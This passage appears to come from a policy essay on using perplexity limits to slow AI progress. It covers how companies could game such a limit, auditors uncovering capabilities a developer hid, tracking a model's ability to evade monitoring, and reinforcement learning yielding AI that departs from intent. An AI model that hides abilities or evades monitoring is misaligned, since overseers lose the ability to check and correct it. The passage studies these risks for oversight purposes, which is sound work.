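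Another drawback is that loss covers only *pretraining*, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the reinforcement learning that follows. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, and scored 137. A limit set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

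Anthropic competes with OpenAI and calculated those scores itself, but similar evidence exists outside both companies. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, analyzed 19 downloadable models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At equal perplexity, newer models gained 6.9 points a year on Epoch's index, while the best downloadable models overall gained 13.3. If the result carried over to the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the pace of progress (the range is 35 to 75 per cent of the current pace). Ivanov doubts it would carry over neatly, because companies under a limit would put more effort into the later stages of training. The gap may have been wider over a longer period. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's published perplexity changed little between GPT-4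 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to shift effort towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intend. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Larsen and colleagues agree that a company could game perplexity, but they still favour a limit if a reasonable outside body enforces it. Auditors could read the training code and data, and could train a model further to bring out abilities that its developer had hidden. Larsen and colleagues expect people to notice blatant gaming and amend the standard. The difficult cases arise when a company changes its training methods for some other reason and perplexity gets worse as a side effect.

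Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes limiting the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. A company could relabel that work, much as New York officers recorded thefts as lost property, so the paper proposes counting doubtful cases towards the limit.

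Perplexity, as first proposed, meets few of the conditions that protected the older measures. It measures only one stage of training, the companies calculate it themselves, and it is easy to fake. But it is likely to be revised, because critics identified its main weaknesses within two weeks, before any limit existed. Vaccination reports did not get that scrutiny before Gavi began paying for them.

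### Observations that would favour each side

Neither Twitter's ranking nor the health-care algorithms were a test of AI on a well-protected measure over several years. Governments and researchers could run such tests. The time spans below are rough minimums.

| Measure that AI works to improve | Independent check | Time span | Result that favours drift | Result that favours tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
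| Emergency waits | Deaths within 30 days; waits reported by patients | 5 years | Recorded waits fall, but deaths and reported waits do not | All three fall |
| Recorded assaults | Hospital visits for assault; surveys of victims | 5 years | Recorded assaults fall while hospital visits rise | Both fall by similar amounts |
| Time spent on a social network | Users' ratings of a random sample of posts, collected by outsiders | 2 years | Time rises and ratings fall | Both rise |
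| Child mortality | Interviews with mothers by people outside the health service | 10 years, for two or three surveys | The official rate falls but the survey rate does not | Both fall |
| Perplexity under an agreed limit | Capability tests by outside auditors | 2 years | Capability at equal perplexity rises faster than before the limit | It rises no faster |

If a measure drifted from its independent check in one of these tests, that alone wouldn't show that AI was the cause, since hospitals and police forces gamed their figures without it. Each test therefore needs similar hospitals, cities or websites where people do the optimizing, for comparison. The evidence against AI would be strong if the gap between the measure and the check were larger where AI did the optimizing, and grew each time a more capable model took over.
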